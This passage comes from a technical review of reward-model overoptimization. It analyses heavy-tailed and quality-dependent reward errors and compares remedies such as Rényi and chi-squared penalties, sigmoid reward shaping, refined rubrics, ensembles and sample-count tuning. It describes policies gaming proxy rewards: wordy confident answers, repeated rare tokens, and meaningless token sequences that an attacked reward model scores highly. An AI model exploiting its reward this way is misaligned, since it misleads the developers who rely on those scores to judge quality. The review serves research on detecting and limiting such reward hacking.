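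The theory predicts that true reward levels off rather than falls as K grows. The experimental fits don't show whether it levelled off or fell, because they use only the height of each peak and ignore the data after it.

The theory is still useful here because it shows that quality-dependent error can be harmless. Its proxy is the best possible estimate of true reward given the data, so responses with a score of u have an average true reward of u. Such a proxy underrates the best responses and overrates the worst, because it pulls uncertain cases towards the average. Its error is therefore negatively correlated with quality, with covariance Var(U) − Var(V), where U is the proxy score and V is the true reward. This covariance never falls below −Var(V), the threshold below which optimization starts to lower true reward. Scarce data can therefore explain a plateau in true reward, but a fall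 also requires the reward model to be overconfident about some of the responses on which it has little data.

### What caused the decline in 2022

Kwa and colleagues attribute the decline that Gao and colleagues measured to errors that depend on quality. They infer this by elimination, because the open reward models they examined looked light-tailed, and by their Theorem 4, light-tailed errors that are independent of quality shouldn't cause overoptimization.

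Newer evidence supports the first premise. To study reinforcement learning under heavy-tailed rewards, Zhang and colleagues had to construct the heavy tails artificially, because commonly used open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. Starling-7B's scores on chat responses looked approximately normal to Kwa and colleagues, yet the same reward model did 16.5 points worse than a random pick on MBPP+. The prompts were different, but together these results show that a reward model with no visible heavy tail can still have harmful quality-dependent errors.

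The argument has two gaps. Its premise about tails comes from open reward models, not OpenAI's, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's may have had heavy-tailed errors, or that a better search might find heavy tails in the open ones. Independent light-tailed errors can also cause a long but temporary decline in quality under best-of-n, as in the earlier example of a mixture of a narrow and a wide Gaussian.

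The 2022 curves don't show which kind of error is present either. Gao and colleagues never reported an average below the starting level, so the never-below-base test doesn't apply. The late part of the decline could help in principle, because under independent heavy-tailed error it must flatten out above the base average, while the fitted best-of-n formula keeps falling. But best-of-60,000 has a KL divergence of only about 10 nats. Under the formula, a curve that peaked at 5 nats would have lost just 17% of its peak gain by 10 nats, which is probably too little to tell the two shapes apart.

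I think quality-dependent errors are the more likely cause, mainly because later experiments found them in real reward models. This is an inference from similar cases, though, and nobody can check it without the original models or their scores.

### Reinforcement learning

Nearly all of this evidence comes from choosing among responses that the base policy already writes. Reinforcement learning can train the policy to regularly write responses that no fixed pool contains, and its results depend on the size of the scores as well as their order. A good best-of-n curve therefore doesn't show that a reward model is safe to train against.

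Recent training experiments reproduce overoptimization. *GRAM* (2025) and *GRAM-R²* (2025) each propose a new kind of reward model and compare it with existing ones by training language models with PPO on a set of 52,000 instructions. With the existing reward models, the "oracle" scores that stood in for true quality began to fall early in training while proxy scores kept rising. *GRAM* reports that reinforcement learning exploited the reward models more than best-of-n did, whereas *GRAM-R²* describes the two as similar.

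Direct preference methods, which train on comparisons without a separate reward model, have the same problem. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the quality of the models they train can start to degrade before the first pass through the training data ends.

Average curves like these fit both explanations, and even a fall below the starting level could come from the learning dynamics described earlier. A more direct test would be to sample many responses per prompt from several checkpoints of a training run and compare the reward model's errors on good and bad responses at each checkpoint. This would show whether the errors depended on quality from the start or began to as the policy changed.

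The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) mentions known examples of exploitation, including wordy, confident answers that score well without being more helpful, and rare tokens that a policy repeats because they happen to raise the score. The first is a typical quality-dependent error. The second is probably quality-dependent too, because a response full of repeated rare tokens is usually a bad response. So a rare, very large error may depend on quality even when it looks like an isolated fault.

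Rank accuracy may also be less informative for reinforcement learning. It predicted the best-of-n failures on PPE well, but Shang and colleagues cite several studies in which it correlated poorly with a language model's performance after training. They tried versions that give less weight to ranking mistakes that are harmless under their theory. These usually correlated better with performance across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

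## Remedies that limit the pull of extreme scores

When a reward model occasionally makes enormous errors, a few responses can dominate optimization. Developers can reduce their influence by penalizing the policy more heavily for making rare responses common, compressing high scores, or selecting less aggressively among samples. All three work well against independent heavy-tailed error. When errors depend on quality, these methods mostly help by stopping optimization sooner, and they can't fix a reward model that ranks bad responses at the top.

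### Charging more for rare responses

The KL penalty fails under heavy tails because it averages the logarithm of the probability ratio π(y)/π₀(y), and logarithms grow slowly. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself:

χ²(π‖π₀) = E_π[π(y)/π₀(y)] − 1.

The Rényi divergence of order α, for α above 1, is

D_α(π‖π₀) = log E_π[(π(y)/π₀(y))^(α − 1)]/(α − 1).

It approaches the KL divergence as α falls to 1, equals log(1 + χ²) at α = 2, and never decreases as α rises.

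The earlier policy gives scores above t a total probability of 1/t. If scores follow a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom and t = 1,000, the policy makes responses above that threshold about 907,000 times more common. KL divergence uses the logarithm of this ratio, which is 13.7, and these responses are a thousandth of the output, so they add only about 0.014 nats to it, but they add 907 to χ², which uses the ratio itself.

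| Threshold t | KL | Rényi, order 2 | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.36 | 2.3 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 4.5 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 6.8 | 907 |

As the policy moves to rarer responses, the KL penalty shrinks and the other two penalties grow. The χ² penalty also limits every other policy if the base policy's scores have finite variance. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the gain in average score is at most the standard deviation of those scores times √χ².

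Some tails are too heavy even for a χ² penalty. If P(U > u) = 1/u^1.5, the scores have a finite mean but infinite variance, and the χ² penalty on the same construction falls from 0.08 at t = 100 to 0.01 at t = 10,000. Only a Rényi penalty of order above 3 grows with t for that construction. In general, a power-law tail with exponent ν requires an order above ν/(ν − 1).

Zhang and colleagues derive the policy that maximizes average score under a Rényi limit. Unless the limit is loose enough to allow only top-scoring responses, the policy reweights the base policy in proportion to

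(U − u₀)₊^(1/(α − 1)),

where the subscript + means that negative values become zero, and a looser limit raises the cutoff u₀. At α = 2 the weights are linear, so a response 1,000 points above the cutoff gets 10 times the weight of one 100 points above it. With the KL penalty, the factor would be e^(900/β).

They also prove that limiting Rényi divergence bounds the gain in average score when the tail shrinks at least as fast as exp(−(x/C)^θ), where C sets the scale and θ can be below 1. This covers some heavy tails, but not log-normal, Pareto or Student-t ones. The bound is very loose. For θ = 1/2 and α = 2, their constants allow a gain of more than 300 times C even at zero divergence. The theorem bounds only the proxy reward, so it can rule out runaway scores but doesn't show that true reward improves.

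The same caution applies to their result for best-of-n. Best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely, so its Rényi divergence is at most log n. This bound limits the growth of the proxy reward, but under independent heavy-tailed error the average quality of the selected response still returns to the base level.

### Training with a Rényi penalty

Zhang and colleagues tested these penalties by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO for up to 1,500 steps. A small reward model provided the proxy reward, and a stronger one served as the gold model. To create heavy tails, they raised the absolute value of each proxy score to the power 1, 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. A power of 8 turns a score of 2 into 256 and a score of 3 into 6,561, but the ranking stays the same.

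With the KL penalty, gold reward rose and then collapsed when the power was above 1. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it usually rose and levelled off. But all runs used the same penalty weight, β = 1, and Rényi divergence never decreases with its order, so the higher orders also penalized any given policy more heavily. The runs therefore can't show whether the shape of the penalty mattered or whether a stronger KL penalty would have worked as well.

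A second test added heavy-tailed random noise to the scores, which is closer to independent error. Gold reward again rose and levelled off, but the test covered only orders 2 to 10, so there is no KL run to compare with.

In a third test, the heavy tails came from attacks on a reward model. The reward model received the policy's output as raw token numbers, without the prompt, which let the policy find meaningless sequences with abnormally high scores. A separate reward model scored the decoded text. Its scores rose and then fell under a KL penalty, but levelled off under Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4. This is the most realistic of the three tests, although the errors the policy exploits probably depend on quality, since meaningless text is a bad answer.

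### A guarantee that doesn't require independence

Laidlaw and colleagues, in *Correlated Proxies*, justify the χ² penalty without assuming anything about tails or independence. They call a proxy "r-correlated" if its correlation with true reward is r > 0 under the base policy. Let ΔU and ΔV be the changes in average proxy and true reward, and σ_U and σ_V their standard deviations under the base policy. Then

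ΔV/σ_V ≥ (1/r)·[ΔU/σ_U − √((1 − r²)·χ²)].

The proof starts by rescaling U and V to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. The part of U that V doesn't linearly explain, U − rV, then has variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a new policy can raise the average of this part by at most √((1 − r²)·χ²), and any further gain in U must come from V.

The guarantee therefore covers quality-dependent error, but it can stop ensuring improvement even when accuracy is near its peak. In the earlier two-group example, where errors on incorrect responses have twice the spread, the correlation r is 0.30. For the best policy at χ² = 0.33, the formula guarantees an accuracy of at least 52%, and actual accuracy is 58%. At χ² = 0.58, accuracy is near its peak of 59%, but the formula no longer guarantees any improvement.

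Beyond the peak, the χ² penalty fails in the same way as the KL penalty. Accuracy falls back to about 50% at χ² = 3.2 and to 33% at χ² = 11. The χ² peak is somewhat higher than the KL penalty's 54%, because linear weights put less emphasis on the very top scores. But a developer has to stop near the peak to benefit, and finding it requires some measure of true quality.

The experiments on language models used a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The table gives the median true reward over five runs at the best penalty weight tried.

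| Training | True reward |
|---|---|
| Base policy | 16.37 |
| No penalty | 9.16 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 |
| χ² penalty | 16.94 |

Using a penalty mattered far more than which penalty was used. The difference between χ² and KL was 0.13, while the standard deviation across the KL runs was 0.27. Without a penalty, true reward fell well below the base level, which suggests quality-dependent error, though the dynamics of reinforcement learning can also cause such a fall.

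For tasks with many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalizing changes in which situations a policy reaches, not just in which actions it chooses. In a simulated insulin-dosing task, a χ² penalty on actions gave a true reward of about −75,000, no better than the base policy's −73,000. Applying the penalty to situations and actions together raised the true reward to −48,000. For a language model that writes one response per prompt, the two penalties are equivalent.

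### Flattening the reward

Bounding the reward removes its heavy tails. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, moving a thousandth of the probability to extreme responses can raise the average by at most 0.001, so a policy can't get a very high average reward from rare responses. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart.

The main systematic comparison is by Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. Their method, Preference as Reward, uses

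σ(U − U_ref),

where U_ref is the score of a reference response to the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is the predicted probability that people would prefer the new response to the reference. The reward is most sensitive when the two scores are equal, which is roughly where training starts, and it levels off as the new response pulls ahead.

Gemma2-2B was trained with PPO for one pass through a preference dataset. DeepSeek-V3 then compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's on a standard benchmark, with a correction for length.

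| Reward used in training | Win rate | Answer length relative to start |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2.2 |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% | 3.4 |
| Log-sigmoid of centred score | 47.6% | 1.7 |
| Score rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1.3 |
| Sigmoid of centred score | 70.8% | 1.3 |

Clipping failed completely even though it bounds each reward, possibly because the bounds rose with the policy's average score. In a separate test, a fixed ceiling reduced overoptimization, and so did raising the KL weight from 0.01 to 0.1. The log-sigmoid levels off at high scores but is unbounded below, and the policy trained with it ended slightly worse than the starting model.

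These results don't show that heavy tails caused the failures. Fu and colleagues suggest that large rewards destabilize the critic, a second network that PPO trains to predict future reward. Consistent with this, the sigmoid helped less with GRPO, which has no critic. The failed runs also produced much longer answers, which suggests that the reward model overrates length.

In further tests, training on raw scores collapsed with Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B but not with Qwen3-4B, while the sigmoid runs stayed stable on all three. The sigmoid did little to improve a run's best checkpoint. It mainly kept the policy near its best for longer, so the exact stopping time mattered less. In a small check of the automated judge, GPT-5-nano, two authors preferred the sigmoid-trained model's answers 70.0% and 71.5% of the time, while the judge preferred them 68.5% of the time.

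Flattening is a mistake when true reward is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits and losses can be huge. Suppose a bet gains 1 with probability 99% and loses 1,000 with probability 1%. It loses about 9 on average, but appears to gain 0.98 if the developer clips rewards to between −1 and 1.

### Flat scores can still have the wrong order

Applying a sigmoid to the scores preserves their ranking, so it doesn't affect best-of-n, but it changes the tilted policy. For small β, that policy roughly keeps the responses that score above log(1/β) and treats them almost equally. The cutoff is about 4.6 at β = 0.01, and raising it to 20 would require β to be about 2 × 10⁻⁹.

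This protects well if the errors are independent and heavy-tailed. The table compares several rules on two earlier examples, one with independent Student-t errors (3 degrees of freedom) and one with Gaussian errors of unequal spread. The base policy is correct half the time in both. The figures for the capped scores are limits as β approaches zero.

| Rule | Independent Student-t errors | Gaussian errors, unequal spread |
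|---|---|---|
| Best-of-1,000 | 58% | Below 1% |
| Tilted policy on sigmoid of score, β = 0.01 | 66% | 10% |
| Weights proportional to points above 3 | 65% | 13% |
| Tilted policy on score capped at 3 | 71% | 25% |
| Tilted policy on score capped at 0.5 | 67% | 63% |

With unequal spreads, most responses at the top of the ranking are wrong. Flattening the scores slows the policy's move towards these responses but doesn't make them correct. With the sigmoid, accuracy peaks at about 58% near β = 0.25, then falls to 53% at β = 0.1 and 10% at β = 0.01.

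The low cap works because it makes all scores above 0.5 equal, which discards the part of the ranking that favours wrong answers. A cap of 3 keeps too much of that part. The developer therefore needs to know where scores stop tracking quality, and can't learn this from the scores alone.

### Choosing less aggressively among samples

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proposes an alternative to best-of-n called InferenceTimePessimism. It approximates the best policy under a χ² penalty through rejection sampling, which draws candidates and randomly accepts or rejects them. More samples improve the approximation, but the penalty weight still determines how strongly the method favours high scores.

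If the reward model's root-mean-square error under the base policy is ε, then by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the average size of its error under a new policy is at most ε·√(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the new policy from the base policy. For best-of-n, 1 + χ² can be as large as n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2. At n = 1,000, the average error could therefore be up to about 22 times ε.

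They also prove a limit that applies to every selection method. It depends on coverage, the average of π*(y)/π₀(y) over responses from a good comparison policy π*. If π* spreads its probability in proportion to π₀ over the best 1% of responses, the coverage is 100. For any method, there are cases where average true reward falls short of the comparison policy's by at least

¼·ε·√coverage.

With ε = 0.1 and a coverage of 100, the shortfall is 0.25. Huang and colleagues prove that their method matches this limit up to constant factors, and that its performance doesn't decline as the number of samples grows. Best-of-n can also do well with the right n, but only under a stricter coverage condition, and its performance declines once n is too large.

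On grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K) with an OpenAssistant reward model, best-of-n accuracy rose and then fell as n increased for several language models, but with the pessimistic rule it rose and levelled off. None of this assumes independent error, but levelling off doesn't guarantee high accuracy. In the unequal-spread example, for example, weights proportional to points above 3 give 13% accuracy however many samples the developer draws.

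### Adapting to each prompt's tail

A cautious rule wastes opportunities when high scores are trustworthy. Best-of-Tails, the method that Hsu and colleagues propose, therefore adjusts its caution for each prompt. It uses the Tsallis divergence,

(E_π[(π(y)/π₀(y))^(α − 1)] − 1)/(α − 1),

which contains the same average as the Rényi divergence but without the logarithm. It approaches KL as α falls to 1 and equals χ² at α = 2.

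Suppose a developer draws 1,024 responses to a prompt. On a scale from 0 to 1, one response scores 0.999 and all the others score 0.1. The method has four steps:

1. **Measure the gaps below the maximum score.** The gap is 0.001 for the outlier and 0.9 for every other response.
2. **Estimate the tail.** The method applies a Hill estimator to the smallest √n gaps, which is 32 here. The estimate is log(0.9/0.001)/32, or about 0.21.
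3. **Choose α.** The formula is α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ is the estimate and κ₀ is a pivot. With κ₀ = 0.1, α is about 1.68.
4. **Pick a response at random with weights (1 + (α − 1)·U/λ)^(1/(α − 1)).** With λ = 0.1, the outlier gets about 9.5 times the weight of any other response, so its chance of winning is about 1%.

With exponential weights and the same λ, the outlier would be selected 89% of the time, and best-of-n would always select it. Best-of-Tails is much safer if the high score is an error, but it almost always misses the outlier if that response really is excellent.

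Hsu and colleagues ran experiments with up to 1,024 samples on mathematics, multiple-choice science and general instructions. For mathematics and science, they paired three language models with four reward models. They report that best-of-n often declined at large n, the pessimistic rule stopped improving early, and Best-of-Tails usually reached a higher true reward than either. In some pairings, Best-of-Tails only matched best-of-n or the pessimistic rule.

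Part of its advantage may come from the formula used for the pessimistic rule. The exact χ² optimum raises its cutoff as the penalty weakens, so it can become as selective as the developer wants. The formula used instead has no moving cutoff, and at α = 2 its weights grow at most in proportion to the score, so a response scoring 1 is never more than twice as likely to win as one scoring 0.5.

In the main experiments, the pivot κ₀ is the median tail estimate across prompts, so α is 1.5 for the median prompt whether the reward model's tails are generally light or heavy. The method can therefore show which prompts have heavier tails than others, but not whether the reward model is safe overall.

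It also cannot detect quality-dependent error, because it uses only scores. If many of the highest scores in a light-tailed distribution belong to wrong answers, a low tail estimate moves α towards 1 and makes the rule favour those answers more strongly.

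## Remedies for errors that depend on quality

If many of the highest-scoring responses are bad, a developer can either correct how those responses are ranked or stop optimization before it reaches them. Both usually require evidence about true quality, because the developer can rarely tell from scores alone which of the top responses are good.

### Which mistakes matter most

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, compare reward models that are wrong about good responses with reward models that are wrong about bad ones. In their analysis, true reward is uniform between 0 and 1. The reward model's only fault is to put responses in the wrong order, so its scores are also uniform between 0 and 1. The KL divergence of the tilted policy then depends only on β, and average true reward is

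∫₀¹ q(u)·e^(u/β) du / (β·(e^(1/β) − 1)),

where q(u) is the true reward of a response with score u. The factor e^(u/β) gives the most weight to mistakes at high scores.

The table applies this formula to two flawed reward models. Each correctly separates the better half of responses from the worse half, but reverses the ranking within one of the halves.

| Reward model | True reward at 0.65 nats | At 2 nats | Limit as β approaches zero |
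|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ranking | 0.81 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Worse half backwards | 0.79 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Better half backwards | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.5 |

If the reward model ranks the better half of responses backwards, true reward peaks at about 0.63 and then falls back to the base average. The same error in the worse half lowers true reward by almost nothing.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that a reward model can guide training well if it ranks the best responses correctly, even if it misjudges most of the others. This holds only if it still scores the misjudged responses below the best ones. Suppose a reward model ranks the best 99% of responses perfectly but puts the worst 1% above all of them. It orders 98% of pairs correctly, yet the response selected by best-of-n has an average true reward of 0.82 at n = 10, 0.37 at n = 100 and about 0.01 at n = 500. A reward model therefore needs to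 be accurate about the responses it scores highest, which may not be the best responses.

### Rubrics that separate good responses

The base policy rarely writes excellent responses, so comparisons between its outputs provide little information about how to rank excellent ones. A stronger model can supply them, but a reward model trained on those responses may learn the stronger model's style instead of what makes its answers good.

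Zhang, Wang and colleagues therefore replaced the learned reward model with rubrics. For each prompt, GPT-4.1 writes a list of yes-or-no criteria with weights from 1 to 3. GPT-4.1-mini then checks a response against each criterion, and the score is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets.

The method refines a rubric by scoring a set of strong responses and asking GPT-4.1 to revise the rubric so that it distinguishes the top two. It then repeats this with the new top two. One medical prompt described a girl with symptoms of cavernous sinus thrombosis, a dangerous blood clot behind the eyes. Two responses made the right diagnosis and tied at 18 out of 20. Among other changes, the revised rubric gave credit for calling for urgent imaging, and the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

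The next table compares rewards used to train Qwen3-8B-Base with the GRPO algorithm on medical prompts. GPT-4.1 judged the win rate against Qwen3-8B, a stronger model. HealthBench is a separate test based on experts' criteria.

| Reward used in training | Win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on base policy's responses | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Reward model trained on Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses | 22.4% | 0.280 |
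| Reward model trained on both | 30.7% | 0.303 |
| Initial rubrics | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Rubrics refined with one pair from a weaker Gemini model | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| Rubrics refined with one pair from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Rubrics refined with four pairs from a pool of 16 strong models | 34.4% | 0.351 |

Adding Gemini's responses to the reward model's training data raised the win rate but not the HealthBench score. This suggests that the reward model learned features that raise an AI judge's ratings without improving the medical advice. The most refined rubrics improved both measures. The HealthBench gain is stronger evidence than the win-rate gain, because GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates.

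In longer runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly on both measures. Repeatedly refining the rubrics delayed the decline but did not prevent it. Rubric scores always lie between 0 and 1, so enormous errors are unlikely to be the cause. Quality-dependent errors are a more plausible cause, though learning dynamics could also have contributed.

Even the refined rubrics often failed to tell good responses apart. On pairs of responses from Qwen3-8B, the most refined rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's preference 47.9% of the time, up from 40.3% for the initial ones. Ties counted as disagreements, so a figure below 50% doesn't mean the rubrics did worse than chance. On pairs from the weaker base model, agreement rose from 66.2% to 69.8%.

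### Removing a known bias

If a developer knows which feature the reward model overrates, such as length, subtracting that feature's effect from the score may be enough. In the earlier three-response example from Gans, the worst response, C, narrowly outscored the best, A, because a spurious feature had a weight of 0.4. Lowering that weight below 0.375 gives A the highest score.

Estimating the weight is harder. Across the base policy's responses, regressing the score on the feature alone gives a slope of −0.16, because the best response happens to have the least of the feature. Correcting the scores with that slope would increase C's lead over A from 0.02 to about 0.15. Regressing on both the feature and quality recovers the true weight of 0.4, but it requires a quality label for each response.

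This kind of correction also can't remove a bias that nobody has identified. For example, a correction for favouring long answers would have missed Tulu-3 8B's failure on mathematics answers without questions, because its top answers were slightly shorter than the rest.

### Labelling the highest-scoring responses

Another option is to retrain the reward model on the responses that optimization favours. Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe regularly collecting new human feedback as the standard but slow and costly remedy for overoptimization.

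The earlier two-group example, where errors on incorrect responses have the wider spread, shows why it matters which responses people label. Only 1.2% of responses score above 4, and about 94% of those are incorrect. A random sample of 1,000 responses would contain about 12 that score above 4, while a sample of 1,000 best-of-100 winners would contain about 700. Both samples need 1,000 labels, but for the second the developer has to generate and score 100,000 responses instead of 1,000.

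One round may not be enough. The retrained reward model will have its own highest-scoring mistakes, and further optimization will favour them.

It takes fewer resources to keep the reward model and use the labels to rerank its scores. In the two-group example, the probability that a response is correct peaks at 70%, at a score of about 1.3. Picking the response closest to that score would be right about 70% of the time at large n, whereas ordinary best-of-n peaks at 59% and then falls towards zero as n grows. Reranking can't do better than 70% here because it can't separate correct and incorrect responses that have the same score.

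### Averaging several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores cancels some of the error. Suppose J models each have error variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The error of the average then has variance

σ²·(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

Averaging ten models with ρ = 0.5 leaves 55% of the variance (0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55), compared with 10% if ρ were 0. Adding more models can't reduce the variance below ρσ², the part they all share.

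In 2023, experiments by Coste and colleagues showed that ensembles often reduce overoptimization. The same year, Eisenstein and colleagues found in *Helping or herding?* that ensembles worked better when their members already differed before reward-model training, but that all members still shared some exploitable faults.

In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab connect the variance formula to best-of-n. If errors have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, the winner's average score exceeds its true quality by at most

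√(2v·log n),

apart from any constant offset in the scores for that prompt. For Gaussian errors, v is the variance of the averaged error. The winner's quality also falls short of the best response in the sample by at most twice this amount on average. The errors may depend on quality.

With σ² = 1 and n = 1,000, the bound is 3.7 for one model and 2.8 for the ten-model ensemble. A single model has the same bound at n = 45, so by this measure, averaging ten correlated models protects about as well as drawing 45 responses instead of 1,000. With ρ = 0.5, even an infinite ensemble would only lower the bound to that of a single model at n = 32.

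The bound on lost quality is loose. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations of 120 settings with Gaussian errors, the average loss never exceeded 12% of the bound. The bound is also useless when errors are large compared with differences in quality. In the two-group example, quality ranges only from 0 to 1, but the bound at n = 100 is about 12.

They also tested every combination of five real reward models on grade-school mathematics problems, with 32 answers per problem from a small language model. On 120 test problems, choosing the answer with the highest average score across all five models gave a correct answer 10.0% of the time, about 2.8 percentage points above the individual models' average accuracy (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). At least one of the 32 answers was correct on 37% of the problems, so averaging missed most of the possible gain. Taking the lowest of the five scores, penalizing disagreement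 or weighting the models by their error covariances did not clearly beat the plain average.

In a separate test with four reward models, the averaged error was about as large as it would be with 1.5 independent models. The estimate of 1.5 may be somewhat low, because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another reward model, which is also noisy.

Averaging can also reduce rare, enormous errors if they affect only one model at a time. When the models' errors are independent and have a power-law tail with exponent ν, a given large error is about J^(ν − 1) times rarer in the average of J models than in one model. For ten models and ν = 3, that is 100 times rarer. The tail keeps its exponent, so average quality still returns to the base level eventually, but at a much larger n. Using the lowest score works better against these errors, because a response would get an enormously inflated score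 only if every model enormously overrated it.

Averaging several reward models can also cancel quality-dependent errors. With ten models that have the error spreads from the two-group example, averaging raises best-of-100 accuracy from 11% to about 82% if their errors are unrelated, but leaves it at 11% if they all make the same errors. An improvement from an ensemble therefore shows that some errors were specific to individual models, but not whether those errors were heavy-tailed or depended on quality.

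### Tuning selection with labelled responses

A developer who can't correct the ranking can still limit how hard selection pushes towards the top. Khalaf and colleagues propose HedgeTune, which uses a sample of responses with both proxy and true scores. It converts the proxy scores to percentiles, estimates the calibration curve Q and, for best-of-n, solves

∫₀¹ Q(u)·(1 + n·log u)·u^(n − 1) du = 0.

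The left-hand side is the rate at which the winner's expected true reward changes with n, so it is zero at a peak. HedgeTune then rounds the solution to a whole number.

The same approach can tune soft best-of-n, which draws n responses and picks one at random with probability proportional to e^(λu), where u is the response's percentile. n stays fixed, and λ controls how strongly the choice favours high scores. At λ = 0, the reward model has no effect on the choice.

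In one test, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and, within the top 5% of proxy scores, made true reward fall as the proxy score rose. From about n = 50, tuned soft best-of-n earned roughly 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. They also trained small proxy reward models on preferences from a larger one and used them to score 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Where true reward rose and then fell, tuning kept it near its peak.

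HedgeTune works whether the decline comes from quality-dependent errors or independent heavy-tailed ones, since both appear in the calibration curve. But it assumes that the best-of-n curve has at most one turning point, and the earlier counterexample shows that this assumption can fail. A single turning point may also be a minimum, where true reward stops falling and starts to rise. The equation then identifies the worst n instead of the best, so a developer should check the curve on both sides of the solution.

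### Capping the number of samples

Gui and colleagues use the split-half method described earlier to cap n. If the four highest-scoring of 32 responses are correct less often than average in one half of the prompts, they choose the most accurate n for that half from a list of values from 1 to 32. Otherwise they keep n = 32.

Across all 65 pairings of reward model and task, the cap raised accuracy by 0.85 percentage points over always using n = 32 (95% interval 0.19 to 1.68). Soft best-of-n with a tuned λ gained 0.68 points, which is not clearly different from the cap's gain. The averages are small because only six pairings had poor top scores overall. In four of those six, the gain from the cap stayed statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

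The condition for applying the cap works better for quality-dependent errors than for independent ones. Under independent heavy-tailed error, the top-scoring responses are still at least as good as average, so the rule would never apply a cap except because of sampling noise. In the two-level example with Student-t errors, a developer using this rule would keep n = 100, although accuracy peaks at n = 11. Choosing n from the measured best-of-n curve would avoid that mistake.

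A cap may also be wrong for a different base policy. Eurus-7B lost 1.1 points of accuracy between its best n and n = 32 on Llama 3 8B's programs, and 17.8 points on Claude 3 Haiku's. A developer who changes the language model therefore needs new labels to set the cap.

### Stopping without labels

The stopping rule that Yano and colleagues propose needs no correctness labels. It fits two Gaussians to the scores, treats the one with the higher mean as the correct responses, and puts the fitted means and standard deviations into the earlier formula for n*. For example, if the means differ by 1.5 and the standard deviations are 1 for the higher group and 1.5 for the lower, the estimated turning point is 90 responses. Sampling stops once the number of responses reaches this estimate, but only if there are at least 32 responses and the lower group has the wider spread.

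The rule fails when incorrect responses have the higher average score, which happened in 11% of the cases that Yano and colleagues examined. If incorrect responses also have the wider spread, the rule treats them as the correct ones, and sampling continues while accuracy falls. If correct responses have the wider spread, the rule may stop sampling before accuracy recovers. This second situation occurred in only 1.4% of cases, or 0.4% if we count only those with a mean gap of at least 1 point. But these figures are based on the true labels, so they don't count cases where the two fitted groups reflect something other than correctness, such as two styles of answer.

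The rule's main assumption probably fails on MBPP+, where most of the reward models with poor top scores favoured incorrect programs even in ordinary comparisons.

Stopping early also doesn't show that errors depend on quality. Independent heavy-tailed errors can make the scores look like a narrow group and a wide group with similar means. If the wide group has a slightly lower mean, the estimated turning point is small and sampling stops at 32.

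The table compares the remedies by the errors they address and what they require.

| Remedy | Errors it addresses | Main cost | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refined rubrics | Wrong order among good responses | A strong model has to write and refine a rubric for each prompt, and another has to check every response | No human labels in the experiments, but strong example responses |
| Subtracting a known bias | Too much credit for one feature, such as length | Can make the ranking worse if the estimate is wrong | Quality labels for responses that vary in the feature |
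| Retraining on high-scoring responses | Any error that people can recognize at the top of the ranking | Repeated rounds of generation, labelling and training | New labels in every round |
| Averaging reward models | Errors that the models don't share, whether heavy-tailed or quality-dependent | Training and running several models | None beyond the usual training data |
| HedgeTune | Any error that gives true reward a single peak | Gives up selection beyond the peak | True scores for a sample of responses |
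| Budget cap | Errors that make top-scoring responses worse than average | Needs new calibration for each base policy | Correctness labels for a pool of responses to many prompts |
| Two-Gaussian stopping rule | Wider spread among incorrect responses that score lower on average | May stop too early or too late | None |
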